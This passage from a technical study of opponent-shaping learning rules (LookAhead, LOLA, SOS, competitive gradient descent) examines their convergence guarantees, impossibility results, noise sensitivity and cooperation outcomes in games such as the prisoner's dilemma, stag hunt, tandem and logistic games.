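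A learning rule that is not invertible everywhere can send a whole region to a single point. If a one-player loss equals (θ − c)²/(2α) on some interval, one gradient step with learning rate α takes every θ in the interval to c. If c lies outside the interval, it could be a local maximum, because the loss can have any smooth shape there. Every player who reached the interval would still end up at c. The SOS proof establishes invertibility only near the saddle, so it does not rule out such jumps to the saddle from farther away.

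## How far do the guarantees reach?

The convergence theorems for LookAhead and SOS assume a small α, an invertible H, a stable fixed point, and players who start close to it. They also assume that derivatives are exact and that every player uses the same rule. If one of these assumptions fails, players may still converge, but in some simple games they don't.

### How small α has to be

The theorems guarantee that some α is small enough but give no value for it. Letcher looked for typical values numerically. He generated a million random matrices H, all invertible and positive semi-definite, for games with two to five players and one to four parameters each. For each matrix, he searched for the largest α, up to a cap of 10, below which every eigenvalue of (I − αH_o)H has a positive real part. These limits had a median of 0.19, a mean of 0.62 and a minimum of 0.03. He concluded that an α of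 about 0.1 is likely to guarantee convergence.

These limits are too high, because convergence requires both eigenvalues with positive real parts and a step short enough not to overshoot. In matching pennies, where L₁ = xy and L₂ = −xy, the eigenvalues are α ± i, so the game passes Letcher's test at every α. But LookAhead players move away from the origin once α exceeds 1. The limits also depend on the scale of the losses, since doubling every loss in a game halves the largest safe α. Letcher built his matrices from random entries between −1 and 1.

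Willi and colleagues proved that LOLA and SOS players also diverge in matching pennies when α is above 1, from every starting point except the origin. Their proof allows any p between 0 and 1 at each step, so a better way of choosing p would not help.

Shaping can make the limit stricter. With a constant p, players converge in this game only if

α² < (1 + 2p)/(1 + p)².

This requires α below 1 for LookAhead and below about 0.87 for LOLA. Between these values, whether SOS players converge depends on where they start. The alignment criterion always permits full shaping in this game, so only the proximity criterion lowers p. At α = 0.9 and b = 0.1, players who start 0.11 from the origin use the whole shaping term, and their squared distance grows by 19% per step. Players who start 0.09 away have a p below 0.01, and their squared distance shrinks by 16% per step. LookAhead players converge from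 either distance. Letcher remarked that a small b may reduce the region from which SOS converges, and in this game the threshold b is exactly the edge of that region.

The same calculations for the tandem game give different limits:

| Rule | Converges in matching pennies | Converges to the equilibrium line in the tandem game |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | never | α < 0.5 |
| LookAhead | α < 1 | α < 0.5 |
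| LOLA | α < 0.87 | never |
| SOS with b = 0.1 | α < 0.87, or α < 1 from inside the threshold | α < 0.5 |
| Competitive gradient descent | every α | every α |

Competitive gradient descent, which responds to the opponent's actual step, divides the squared distance from the origin in matching pennies by 1 + α² at each step, so it converges faster when α is larger. LookAhead fails at large α because it predicts that the opponent will take a naive step, and that prediction becomes too inaccurate. When Willi and colleagues ran the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, SOS and LOLA players diverged, but players using competitive gradient descent did not. However, competitive gradient descent requires players to solve a system of linear equations at every step.

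### Singular Hessians

Letcher and colleagues used the tandem game to show the advantage of SOS over LOLA, but the convergence theorem does not cover that game because H is singular there. Under SOS, as under the other algorithms, x − y stays constant, so only the sum s = x + y has to converge.

The riders reach the line s = 1, but their starting point determines where on the line they stop. If they start near (0.5, 0.5) with x − y = 0.01, they end at (0.505, 0.495). So no point on the line attracts all the starting points around it. The theorem would guarantee that attraction if H were invertible.

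Letcher and colleagues gave another reason why SOS cannot diverge in the tandem game, namely that H is positive semi-definite everywhere. This condition isn't sufficient by itself, because H is also positive semi-definite everywhere in matching pennies, where SOS diverges at large α. A small α does not always prevent divergence either. If L₁ = −x and L₂ = −y, H is zero everywhere and both players increase their parameters forever.

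When H is singular, even a maximum can count as a stable fixed point. The one-player loss L = −x⁴ has its maximum at x = 0, where its second derivative is zero. This point meets the definition of stability, but gradient descent started anywhere nearby moves away from it.

Singular Hessians are normal in neural networks. The generative adversarial networks that Letcher and colleagues trained consisted mostly of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling such a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. A fixed point of the game therefore usually lies on a curve of fixed points. H is singular along that curve, so the theorem does not explain why SOS did well in that experiment.

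### Games with no stable fixed point

Some games have a good equilibrium that does not count as stable. One is the variant of the strict Nash example with the losses

L₁ = x²/2 + 2xy + 2y² and L₂ = y²/2 + 2xy + 2x².

The origin, its only fixed point, is a strict Nash equilibrium and a global minimum of both losses, yet it is a strict saddle.

LookAhead players move away from the origin along the line (t, −t), where each player's loss is t²/2. At α = 0.1, each step multiplies t by 1.12. If the players start at t = 1, each player's loss rises from 0.5 to about 47 after 20 steps and continues to grow without limit.

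LOLA players still move outwards along the line (t, −t), by 8% per step at α = 0.1. The shaping term χ includes the derivatives of 2y² and 2x², which do not appear in ξ or H, and it points back towards the origin along this line, but it is too weak to stop them. SOS players move outwards at the same rate once they are outside the threshold b. Raising α does not make LOLA converge, because the players stop moving outwards along (t, −t) only at α = 1/2, and from α = 1/6 upwards they no longer approach the origin along the diagonal (t, t).

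This result is consistent with the theorems. Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS avoids strict saddles, and here the strict saddle is the best outcome for both players. Letcher called the example pathological because each player can raise the other's loss and the other has no way to respond. But loss terms that allow this need not be exotic, since the tandem game has them too.

### Why no rule can always converge

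Local convergence results don't cover players who start far from a stable fixed point. For a single loss, gradient descent has a global guarantee under mild conditions. It converges to a point where the gradient is zero if the loss is smooth enough and goes to infinity in every direction, and if α is small enough for the starting point.

In his 2020 paper on global convergence, Letcher proved that no sensible learning rule can have a similar guarantee for games. He called a rule reasonable if it stops only where ξ = 0 and almost never converges to a strict maximum, a fixed point where uᵀHu is negative for every non-zero u. He then constructed a two-player game with the losses

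L₁ = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + xy + g and L₂ = y⁶/6 − y²/2 − xy − g,

where g = ¼[y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²)]. Both losses go to infinity in every direction, but the only fixed point is the origin, which is a strict maximum.

Players in this game can diverge to infinite losses, keep moving forever within a bounded region, or converge to either the maximum or a point where some player still has a non-zero gradient. A reasonable rule excludes both kinds of convergence, so its players never converge. This failure comes from the game rather than from any particular rule. A single loss that goes to infinity in every direction must have a minimum. Two such losses each have a minimum, but the players' gradients need not both be zero at the same good point.

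Letcher ran this game 1,000 times at α = 0.01 with algorithms including LookAhead, LOLA, SOS and competitive gradient descent. In every run, the players kept cycling.

He also proved non-convergence for these algorithms in a simpler zero-sum game,

L₁ = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4 = −L₂.

For very small steps, the squared distance from the origin, r² = x² + y², shows why. It changes at a rate proportional to r² − (x⁴ + y⁴), which is positive for r between 0 and 1 and negative for r above √2. Players therefore move outwards from near the origin and inwards from far away, and end up in the ring between r = 1 and r = √2. They cannot settle there because the ring contains no fixed point. The response and shaping terms change the update only by an amount proportional to α, so for small α SOS players stay close to the ring for any p.

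A good fixed point does not guarantee convergence either. Letcher showed this by changing his first game inside a tiny disc around the origin, which turned the maximum into a strict minimum. The local theorem for SOS holds at this minimum, but the region where it guarantees convergence can be arbitrarily small. For any reasonable rule and any fixed, bounded distribution of starting points, a small enough disc makes the players cycle or diverge with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

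Letcher left open whether such cycles occur in the large games that people train in practice, like generative adversarial networks. His examples have only two parameters, and he designed them to prevent convergence.

### A barrier from the shape of the equilibrium set

Another impossibility result concerns games with limits on the players' parameters. Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, studied points where no player can improve to first order by moving within the limits. A player's gradient need not be zero at such a point, because following it may lead outside the permitted region.

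They considered learning rules that leave each of these equilibria fixed and make the whole set a stable global attractor, meaning that players approach the set from every starting point and stay close to it if they start close. They proved that no continuous, deterministic rule can do this if the equilibria form a loop and the permitted region is closed, bounded and free of holes, like a box.

To see why, suppose that many steps of the learning rule bring every point of the box into a thin tube around the loop but leave the points on the loop where they are. Inside the box, the loop can shrink continuously to a point. Applying the same steps to every stage of this shrinking would shrink the loop to a point inside the tube, which is impossible. The full theorem uses cohomology, a way of counting holes, and also covers sets with higher-dimensional holes.

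The simplest example in the paper is a zero-sum game with quadratic payoffs, where each player chooses a point in a three-dimensional cube. The equilibria are one isolated point and a closed path of six edges. The barrier still holds if the game changes slightly, or if the target consists of sufficiently good approximate equilibria.

The theorem covers gradient play in continuous time and projected gradient steps, which return players to the box whenever they leave it. It also covers rules whose step size changes over time and, under similar conditions on the memory, rules with momentum or other finite memory. It does not cover randomised or discontinuous rules, rules that aim for one selected equilibrium, or rules that keep moving along the equilibrium set.

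Soleymani and colleagues do not discuss LookAhead or SOS, but we can check both in their quadratic game. At each equilibrium on the loop, both players choose the same point, player 2's gradient is zero, and player 1's preferred move leads out of the cube. The response and shaping terms push player 2 outward in the same direction. Projection returns both players to where they were, so projected LookAhead and projected LOLA leave every equilibrium fixed. Both rules are continuous, so the barrier applies to them at every α.

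SOS falls outside the theorem only because p jumps at the threshold b. If p₂ rose smoothly to 1 instead, SOS would be continuous in this game and the theorem would apply. So the jump has no obvious practical advantage.

The barrier is consistent with the local convergence theorem, which concerns a single isolated fixed point with no limits on the parameters. It also does not rule out LookAhead players reaching the equilibrium set from every starting point, as long as some players who start near the set first move far away from it.

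### Noisy gradients

The proofs assume that players know ξ, H_o and χ exactly, but in most applications players estimate them from samples. If the estimate of ξ has total variance v and its length rarely exceeds b, then at a fixed point p averages about v instead of zero, so a small part of the shaping term remains.

In the tandem game, this does little harm. At α = 0.1 and v = 0.01, with b = 0.5 and an exact χ, the riders settle around s = 1.0025, compared with 1.333 for LOLA. But if the noise is large compared with b, the proximity criterion rarely takes effect. At s = 1, about half of the noisy estimates then place the riders below the equilibrium, and the alignment criterion sets p = 1. On average, each rider pushes forward by about 0.02 per step, half as much as a LOLA rider. A small b therefore makes SOS more sensitive to noise.

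Players could reduce this bias by estimating ξ twice from independent samples and using the inner product of the two estimates in place of ‖ξ‖². This product equals the true squared length on average, but it can be negative in individual cases, and replacing negative values with zero brings back part of the bias.

Noise also affects LookAhead, which has no shaping term. With a constant learning rate, noisy learners hover around a fixed point instead of converging to it. On a single loss such as θ²/2, a smaller learning rate brings them closer. In matching pennies, the mean squared distance of LookAhead players from the origin settles at

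v(1 + α²)/(1 − α²),

which is never below v. Lowering α weakens the inward pull as much as it weakens the noise, since both change the squared distance by an amount proportional to α². Players could get closer by keeping the look-ahead rate fixed and lowering only the learning rate.

The original paper comes closest to testing SOS with noise in its experiment with generative adversarial networks, which learned from random samples of data. SOS stayed stable there in the long run, unlike LOLA. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test of the leftover shaping push, because χ vanishes at every fixed point of a two-player zero-sum game, so even a large p would do little damage there. The tandem and prisoner's dilemma experiments, where χ matters more, used exact gradients.

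Noise does not reliably free players from cycles, either. As Letcher's 2020 paper discusses, Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher showed that noisy versions of gradient descent and related methods with shrinking steps can converge, with arbitrarily high probability, to attractors that are not equilibria.

### When only one player uses SOS

The convergence theorems describe a joint update in which all players follow the same rule. Letcher's variant with a separate p for each player lets players shape their opponents by different amounts, but they all still use SOS.

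The eigenvalue argument also covers some cases where players use different learning rules. Naive learning, LookAhead and SOS all preserve fixed points, and near a fixed point their updates differ from ξ only by terms proportional to α. If every eigenvalue of H has a positive real part, any mixture of these players converges locally when α is small enough. The argument doesn't extend to LOLA, which may not preserve the fixed point.

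Purely imaginary eigenvalues are harder. In matching pennies, let player 1 use LookAhead and player 2 be naive, with the same α. The joint update multiplies the players' position by the matrix with rows (1 − α², −α) and (α, 1). Its determinant is 1, and for any α below 2 its eigenvalues are complex numbers of modulus 1. The players therefore circle the origin forever, without converging to it or diverging from it.

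Replacing the LookAhead player with an SOS player helps only slightly. The shaping term pulls the players toward the origin, but its coefficient p shrinks with the square of their distance from it. Suppose the SOS player computes p from both players' gradients, with α = 0.1. Starting at a distance of 0.1, the pair takes roughly 10,000 steps to halve its squared distance from the origin, while two SOS players take about 70.

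This is consistent with Zhang and Lesser's proof that one forecasting player is enough, because they let the learning steps become infinitely small while keeping the forecast fixed. In this game, a single LookAhead player is enough for convergence with small steps if its look-ahead rate is larger than the common learning rate. If the rates are equal, the overshoot exactly cancels the inward pull.

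SOS may not converge against a LOLA player. Suppose rider 1 in the tandem game uses LOLA and rider 2 uses SOS with its own p, at α = 0.1 and a = b = 0.5. The sum s settles at about 1.16, but rider 1 keeps pushing harder and rider 2 keeps giving way. Rider 2's loss rises without limit by about 0.042 per step, only slightly less than the 0.05 per step for a naive rider.

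## Does SOS still learn to cooperate?

LookAhead already converges near stable fixed points, so SOS is worth its extra steps only if its players cooperate where LookAhead players do not. Letcher provided the first evidence in 2018 by comparing SOS with LOLA, LookAhead, naive learning and symplectic gradient adjustment in three iterated games. Each rule played against itself in 300 runs of 500 steps. The players' log-odds started at random values around zero, the value at which a player chooses each action half the time. Letcher set α = 1, a = 0.5 and b = 0.1.

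### Three iterated games

The three games were the iterated prisoner's dilemma, iterated matching pennies and the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. A hare is worth 1 whatever the other hunter does. A stag is worth 2 to each hunter, but only if both hunt it. Losses are the negatives of these values, so −2 is the best result.

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma: mean loss | Match with tit-for-tat | Stag hunt: mean loss | Choices of stag | Matching pennies: at equilibrium |
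|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOS | 1.06 | 78.9% | −1.90 | 62.9% | 100% |
| LOLA | 1.09 | 80.3% | −1.89 | 61.7% | 100% |
| Symplectic gradient adjustment | 1.77 | 34.9% | −1.61 | 57.5% | 97.0% |
| LookAhead | 1.93 | 24.2% | −1.58 | 52.3% | 96.1% |
| Naive learning | 2.00 | 20.3% | −1.63 | 53.2% | 0% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, SOS and LOLA players come close to a loss of 1, the value of full cooperation. Their losses differ by 0.03, which is less than two standard errors, so the difference does not show that SOS is better. The LookAhead losses have a standard deviation of 0.24, about what we would see if 7% of pairs cooperated and the rest defected.

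Always defecting already gives a 20% match with tit-for-tat, so naive learners show almost no reciprocity. SOS players have a lower loss than LOLA players but match tit-for-tat slightly less often, because players can cooperate without playing tit-for-tat. For example, if both always cooperate, their responses to a defection don't affect their losses.

Shaping also helps in the stag hunt, although hunting the stag together and hunting the hare together are both equilibria there, and even naive learners often hunt the stag. If each player hunts the stag half the time, both are indifferent between stag and hare, and their own gradients are zero. The shaping term still pushes each player towards the stag in every situation, most strongly after the other player has hunted it. LookAhead players do no better than naive learners in this game.

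In matching pennies, LookAhead failed to reach the equilibrium in 3.9% of cases, probably because the players started too far from it. Letcher suggested that α = 1 might be too large for the convergence guarantee, but the limit near the equilibrium is higher. There, the iterated game splits into five separate copies of the simple game with losses cxy and −cxy, where c is 0.25 for the opening move and 0.5625 for each of the other four situations. LookAhead converges in such a game when αc is below 1, so the larger c limits α to about 1.8.

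### Where tit-for-tat comes from

The first training step shows why SOS players learn to reciprocate. If both players start by cooperating half the time in every situation, all four outcomes of a round are equally likely, and we can work out the updates by hand. Letcher trained the players on the discounted total loss, which at γ = 0.96 is 25 times the average loss per round.

On this scale, player 1's own gradient is 0.25 for the opening move and 1.5 in each of the four later situations. All five values are positive, so a naive learner cooperates less in every situation.

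The shaping term χ is 4.35 in the two states where player 2 has just cooperated, −4.35 in the two where it has just defected, and 0 for the opening move. Since a LOLA step adds α²χ to the log-odds of cooperating, shaping makes player 1 more likely to cooperate after player 2 cooperates and less likely to after it defects. This moves player 1 towards tit-for-tat, except on the opening move. If player 1 reciprocates, player 2 will spend two fewer years in prison in the next round if it cooperates in this one, so its gradient shifts towards cooperation.

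The response term pushes in the same direction, but only a quarter as strongly. Player 1 expects player 2 to cooperate less, so it shifts weight from situations that follow player 2's cooperation to those that follow player 2's defection.

After one step at α = 1, the players cooperate with these probabilities:

| Rule | Opening move | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
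|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | 44% | 18% | 18% |
| LookAhead | 44% | 40% | 7% |
| LOLA and SOS | 44% | 98% | 0.1% |

SOS takes the full LOLA step here because both of its criteria allow p = 1. The length of ξ is 4.3, far above the threshold b = 0.1. The shaping part also lies within 90° of the LookAhead update. That update lowers cooperation mainly after defections, as tit-for-tat requires.

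Once both players reciprocate, a player's own gradient favours cooperation, because defecting provokes defection in return. Later steps therefore make the opening move cooperative too. Shaping can then fade without undoing cooperation, since even LookAhead players have a reason to keep cooperating. Letcher found that the average p fell to zero during training in every game he tested.

SOS can cooperate because shaping acts at full strength early in training, when the players' strategies are still far from any equilibrium. Shaping influences which equilibrium they approach, and LookAhead then keeps them near it.

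### The logistic game

Letcher designed the logistic game to isolate this choice between equilibria. Each player has one parameter, and the losses are

L₁ = 4σ(x)(1 − 2σ(y)) and L₂ = 4σ(y)(1 − 2σ(x)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1. A small extra term in both losses grows with distance from the origin and keeps the equilibria finite. There are two stable fixed points, near (5, 5) and (−5, −5). Both players have a loss of −3.86 at the first and 0.09 at the second. The origin is a strict saddle between them.

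He ran each rule 300 times for 100 steps at α = 1, with both parameters starting between −0.5 and 0.5. LOLA players reached the better equilibrium in every run, and naive learners reached it in 48.7% of runs. Naive learners succeed about half the time because their update is symmetric. Reversing the signs of both parameters reverses the update, so for every start that leads to the better equilibrium, the start with opposite signs leads to the worse one. LookAhead has the same symmetry.

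Shaping breaks this symmetry because each player always gains when the other's parameter rises. If both LOLA players start at −0.3, they move to −0.12, then to 0.26, and continue to the better equilibrium. They miss it only if they start low enough, below about −0.48 when both start at the same value, so almost the whole range of starting points in the experiment leads to the better equilibrium.

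SOS players could not do this in the logistic game alone. If both start at the same negative value, LookAhead lowers both parameters by equal amounts, while shaping raises both by equal amounts. Because these directions are exactly opposite, the alignment criterion prevents shaping from outweighing LookAhead. From −0.3, SOS players would move to −0.41 and continue to the worse equilibrium. This happens for any a and b between 0 and 1. At a = 0.5, it also happens from unequal starts if both parameters are negative, which covers about a quarter of the starting points.

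In a symmetric game with one parameter per player, SOS players who start at the same point always move in LookAhead's direction. SOS players can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because they have several parameters, so the shaping term can change their strategies without directly opposing LookAhead.

### The dual game

Letcher tested SOS in a "dual" game, in which the same two players play the logistic game and the humility game at once, with separate parameters for each. The humility game is the version of the tandem game in which LOLA overshoots an equilibrium line. Letcher divided its losses by five to bring them closer in size to those of the logistic game. He did not report results for SOS in the logistic game alone.

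| Rule | Mean loss | Reached the better logistic equilibrium | Reached the humility equilibrium line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOS | −3.85 | 99.8% | 100% |
| LOLA | 0.59 | 99.9% | 0% |
| LookAhead | −1.90 | 50.3% | 100% |
| Naive learning | −1.89 | 49.3% | 100% |

Only SOS players did well in both halves. LOLA players gained as much in the logistic half, but they each lost about 4.4 by overshooting in the humility half, which more than cancelled the gain.

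SOS succeeded in the logistic half because of the humility half, which shares the same p. The alignment criterion compares the shaping term with LookAhead's update across all parameters together. At the start, LookAhead moves each player's humility parameter by about 1.6, but moves a logistic parameter that starts at −0.3 by only about 0.2. The humility half therefore dominates the comparison, and the criterion allows full shaping even though shaping opposes LookAhead in the logistic half. As a result, two players who start at −0.3 in the logistic half move to −0.12 and then 0.26, exactly as LOLA players do.

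The dual game therefore shows that SOS can combine shaping with convergence, but it doesn't show that SOS does both in each half separately. An unrelated game with a large gradient can determine whether SOS players shape their opponents' learning.

When Letcher and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks on a mixture of Gaussians, SOS, LOLA and symplectic gradient adjustment covered all the Gaussians within 8,000 iterations. LookAhead also covered them all, but much later. Naive learning kept collapsing onto a few Gaussians or jumping between them. This test is weak evidence about cooperation, because the two networks have opposing goals.

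### Later comparisons

Willi and colleagues (2022) included SOS in their tests of COLA, which trains players to predict each other's steps correctly. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma with a look-ahead rate of 1, SOS and both versions of LOLA again learned tit-for-tat, while competitive gradient descent led to mutual defection. At a look-ahead rate of 0.03, every method they compared led to defection.

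The SOS players who crashed in their game of chicken used a look-ahead rate of 0.5. In this version, a driver who swerves alone loses 1, a driver who goes straight alone gains 1, and both lose 100 if they crash. If both drivers start by swerving half the time, the first-order updates point in these directions:

| Look-ahead rate | LookAhead | LOLA | SOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.08 | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |
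| 0.08 to 0.16 | Swerve | Straight | Swerve |
| Above 0.16 | Straight | Straight | Straight |

SOS thus protects the drivers from LOLA's mistake only in the middle range. At 0.5, LookAhead itself points towards a crash, so the alignment criterion permits full shaping, which pushes the same way. If the learning rate is also 0.5, the first step lowers each driver's log-odds of swerving by about 33. Both drivers then go straight with probability close to 1. Their gradients nearly vanish at such extreme log-odds, so they can't learn to swerve.

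SOS has a different weakness in the ultimatum game. Player 1 proposes to split $10 either equally or with $8 for itself and $2 for player 2. Player 2 always accepts the equal split but can reject the unequal one, which leaves both with nothing. Player 2 could get an equal split by becoming more likely to reject the unequal offer, because player 1 would then gain by proposing the equal one.

Hutter showed that an SOS player in this position never learns to reject if each player computes its own p. Accepting $2 is always better than getting nothing, so player 2's LookAhead update points towards acceptance, and an SOS player with a single parameter cannot move in the opposite direction. A LOLA player can learn to reject if its look-ahead rate is high enough, which in the first-order version means above about 0.47 when both players start at 50%.

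Willi and colleagues compared COLA with SOS, LOLA and competitive gradient descent. At a high look-ahead rate, only COLA consistently led to the equal split. At low rates, all the methods led to the unequal split.

Qiao and colleagues later used SOS as a baseline for their preference-based method, with 100 runs per game. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, SOS and LOLA players both had a loss of 1.00, compared with 2.00 for competitive gradient descent, which supports the original result. In the ultimatum game, the two SOS players received $6.89 and $3.01 on average, about what they would get if a third of the runs ended in an equal split and the rest in an unequal one.

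SOS did worse in their stag hunt than in Letcher's. Its players had a loss of −0.90, close to the −1 that both get from hunting hares, when they could have reached −4 by hunting the stag together. LOLA and competitive gradient descent gave the same result. The game was harder because a player who hunts the stag alone loses 10. Hunting the stag is the better choice only if the other player does so more than 11/12 of the time, compared with half the time in Letcher's game. The players also met only once, so they could not reward or punish earlier choices.

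Shaping made almost no difference in random games either. Qiao and colleagues generated 5,000 games with whole-number payoffs between −7 and 7. The average losses were −2.58 for SOS, −2.59 for LOLA and −2.57 for competitive gradient descent, which does no shaping. So SOS's success in the prisoner's dilemma does not carry over to an average game.

Players can also reciprocate in a single round if they can predict each other's choices. Hutter let each player respond to a prediction of how the other would act towards it. To keep the predictions from depending on each other endlessly, each player had to ignore its prediction at least 0.1% of the time. Opponent-aware learning then reliably led to mutual cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, whereas naive learners always defected. In chicken, good outcomes were much harder to reach because each player tried to make the other swerve.

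### Does cooperation need a large α?

The convergence theorems for SOS require a small α, but the original experiments used α = 1. The calculation for the prisoner's dilemma shows why a small α makes cooperation harder. When both players start by cooperating half the time, the LOLA update after the opponent has cooperated is

1.5 − 5.44α,

where 1.5 comes from the player's own gradient and 5.44α from the response and shaping terms together. Players step against this number, so they become more cooperative only if α is above about 0.28. At α = 0.03, the number is 1.34, and LOLA players reduce their cooperation almost as fast as naive learners. This agrees with the defection that Willi and colleagues observed at that rate.

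Below 0.28, players could still learn to cooperate later in training. Their cooperation declines more slowly after cooperation than after defection, so some reciprocity develops. The outcome depends on whether they reciprocate strongly enough before cooperation disappears.

The threshold also depends on the scale of the losses. If they were averaged per round, the threshold would be about 7 instead of 0.28, so α = 1 would be a small rate.

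In the logistic game, a smaller α shrinks the set of starting points from which LOLA succeeds. If both players start at the same value, they reach the better equilibrium only when that value is above about −0.09 at α = 0.1, compared with −0.48 at α = 1. With the same range of random starts, LOLA's success rate would fall from 100% to roughly two-thirds.

The dual game worked at α = 1 partly because Letcher divided the humility losses by five, which reduced the effective rate in that half to 0.2. In the original humility game at α = 1, LookAhead players would never move, just as in the tandem game at α = 1/2.

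The conflict is less severe in the prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat cooperates or defects with certainty, which requires infinite log-odds, so players can approach it but never reach it. The local convergence theorem covers only fixed points with finite parameters, so it does not apply to tit-for-tat. As the players approach tit-for-tat, all the second derivatives shrink, and even α = 1 becomes small enough for stable learning. A large α can therefore shape the opponent strongly at the start without making the players unstable at the end.

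Games such as tandem and chicken have no such safeguard. Combining a small learning rate with a large look-ahead rate, as Letcher suggested for LOLA, does not remove the conflict. In the tandem game, SOS players near the equilibrium move away from it when the look-ahead rate exceeds 1/2, however small the learning rate is.

Qiao and colleagues give α = 0.1 as an example setting. If they used it for the prisoner's dilemma with the discounted total loss, their SOS players learned to cooperate at a rate below the threshold of 0.28. But their LOLA players' average loss in the tandem game was about 1.3, and α = 0.1 would give 0.44, so they probably used a larger rate at least there. Willi and colleagues reported results for the prisoner's dilemma only at rates of 0.03 and 1, which leaves a wide range in which cooperation could begin.

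## What cooperation is lost by keeping players at fixed points?

SOS can converge only to fixed points, so its players give up any gain they could make by settling somewhere else. Letcher gives an example in his thesis, a variant of matching pennies with losses

L₁ = xy − y and L₂ = −xy + x.

The added terms, −y and x, each depend only on the opponent's parameter, so they leave ξ and H unchanged. The origin is still the only fixed point, and both losses are zero there. Neither player can change its own loss by moving alone, but player 1 would benefit if y rose, and player 2 would benefit if x fell. If they move together to (−t, t), their losses become −t − t² and −t + t², so both gain for any t between 0 and 1.

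LOLA players find part of this gain. The shaping term is χ = (1 − x, 1 − y), and the players step against

(y + 2αx − α, −x + 2αy − α).

From the origin, both parameters rise at first. Player 1 raises x because player 2 will then want to raise y, and player 2 raises y because player 1 will then want to lower x. Both expectations are roughly right, and the players come to rest at

x = α(2α − 1)/(1 + 4α²), y = α(1 + 2α)/(1 + 4α²).

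The thesis gives y = 2α/(1 + 4α²), which does not satisfy its equations; solving them again gives the value above. Both losses are still negative for every α between 0 and 1/2, as Letcher concludes. At α = 0.1 the players settle at about (−0.077, 0.115), with losses of −0.124 and −0.068.

SOS players cannot stay at LOLA's resting point. With α = 0.1 and a = b = 0.5, p is about 0.02 for a pair that starts there. The pair moves closer to the origin at every step, and both losses return to zero.

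Unlike in the tandem game, the choice between learning rules is not a prisoner's dilemma here. At α = 0.1, the pairs settle at these losses, with player 1's given first:

| | Player 2 uses LookAhead | Player 2 uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 uses LookAhead | 0, 0 | −0.011, −0.097 |
| Player 1 uses LOLA | −0.097, 0.009 | −0.124, −0.068 |

Each player does better with LOLA whatever the other uses, and both do better if both use it.

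### When leaving an equilibrium pays

A short calculation shows what separates this game from tandem. Take a symmetric game in which each player has one parameter. At a symmetric stable fixed point, let h be the second derivative of a player's loss in its own parameter, k the mixed derivative ∇₁₂L₁, and s the rate at which a player's loss changes with the other's parameter. For small α, LOLA players rest close to the point where ξ = αχ. If both parameters shift by t, each entry of ξ becomes (h + k)t, while each entry of χ is about ks. So t is about αks/(h + k), and each player's loss changes by

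αks²/(h + k).

At a stable fixed point with an invertible H, h + k is positive, so the sign depends on k. If k is positive, a player who pushes harder gives the other a reason to retreat, as in the tandem game, and two LOLA players both lose. If k is negative, the other has a reason to follow, and both gain. Economists call these cases strategic substitutes and strategic complements. For example, k is −1 when L₁ = x² − xy − y and L₂ = y² − xy − x. LOLA players leave the origin and settle at x = y = α, where each has a loss of −α. SOS players near the origin return to it, where each has a loss of 0.

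Letcher's proposed ideal is a local strong Nash equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium from which no small joint move lowers every player's loss. The origin of his matching-pennies variant does not meet this definition.

But LOLA does not reach a strong Nash equilibrium there either, because the game has none. The point where it settles is not even a Nash equilibrium, since player 1 could still lower its loss by lowering x. The gain is also small compared with what the players could achieve together. If they held y at 1/2 and kept lowering x, both losses would fall without limit.

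Players can miss joint gains for reasons other than the preservation of fixed points. Letcher's thesis also contains the game L₁ = 2x² + 3xy and L₂ = 2y² + 3xy. The origin is a stable fixed point, yet both losses fall to −t² if the players move to (t, −t). LOLA players stay at the origin too, because neither loss changes to first order with the other player's parameter there, so χ is zero.

Levi and colleagues found that players can benefit from a fixed point that, according to the theory, they should avoid. They studied the game from Letcher's 2020 paper whose only fixed point is a strict maximum, and in which the usual learning rules cycle forever. If each player instead commits to the strategy that would be best against an optimal reply, both choose this fixed point, the origin, and receive a reward of 0. They calculated that a player who commits would expect only −0.654 if the other replied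 optimally, so each does better when the other commits too. Players who cycle periodically receive less than −1.

### Good and bad equilibria get the same protection

The local convergence theorem applies to every stable fixed point with an invertible H, however bad the losses are there. In the logistic game, for example, SOS is guaranteed to converge to whichever equilibrium it starts close enough to, even the worse one. The theorem about strict saddles doesn't rule out the worse equilibrium, since it only excludes points that are not stable.

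The same is true in practice of mutual defection and tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, although the theorem covers neither. The length of ξ shrinks towards zero near both and does not measure how good an equilibrium is, so the proximity criterion turns off shaping near mutual defection just as it does near tit-for-tat.

This is why b has to be small. Suppose both players cooperate with the same probability in every situation and train on the discounted total loss. The criterion then takes effect once that probability falls below about 0.3% at b = 0.1, or about 1.5% at b = 0.5. A small b gives players longer to escape from defection, but it does not bias the criterion toward cooperation.

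The alignment criterion also treats good and bad equilibria alike. Near a bad equilibrium, LookAhead points towards it, and the criterion limits any shaping that would pull the players away.

### A rule that leaves only to help

One might want a rule that leaves an equilibrium only if both players benefit. Soft second-order LOLA seems to be such a rule. Each player responds to a predicted LOLA step without trying to change it, and by Letcher's result, both players' losses fall when they leave a Nash equilibrium.

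But his proof needs an unstated assumption, that each player's loss changes to first order with the other's parameters. Without it, one player's loss can rise, as when L₁ = x² + xy and L₂ = y² + xy + x. At the origin, player 2 would benefit if x fell, but changing y has no first-order effect on player 1's loss. Player 1 expects player 2 to increase y and responds by moving x to −α³, while y stays at 0. Player 2's loss falls by α³ and player 1's rises by α⁶.

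A more serious limit is that the proof covers only the first step. In the matching-pennies variant, that step takes the players from the origin to (−α³, α³), where both losses are negative, as the proof predicts. But once x is below zero, player 2's own gradient pushes y down, which hurts player 1. At α = 0.1 the players spiral in to about (−0.011, −0.009), where player 2 has a loss of −0.011 and player 1 has a loss of 0.009, which is worse than player 1's loss at the equilibrium.

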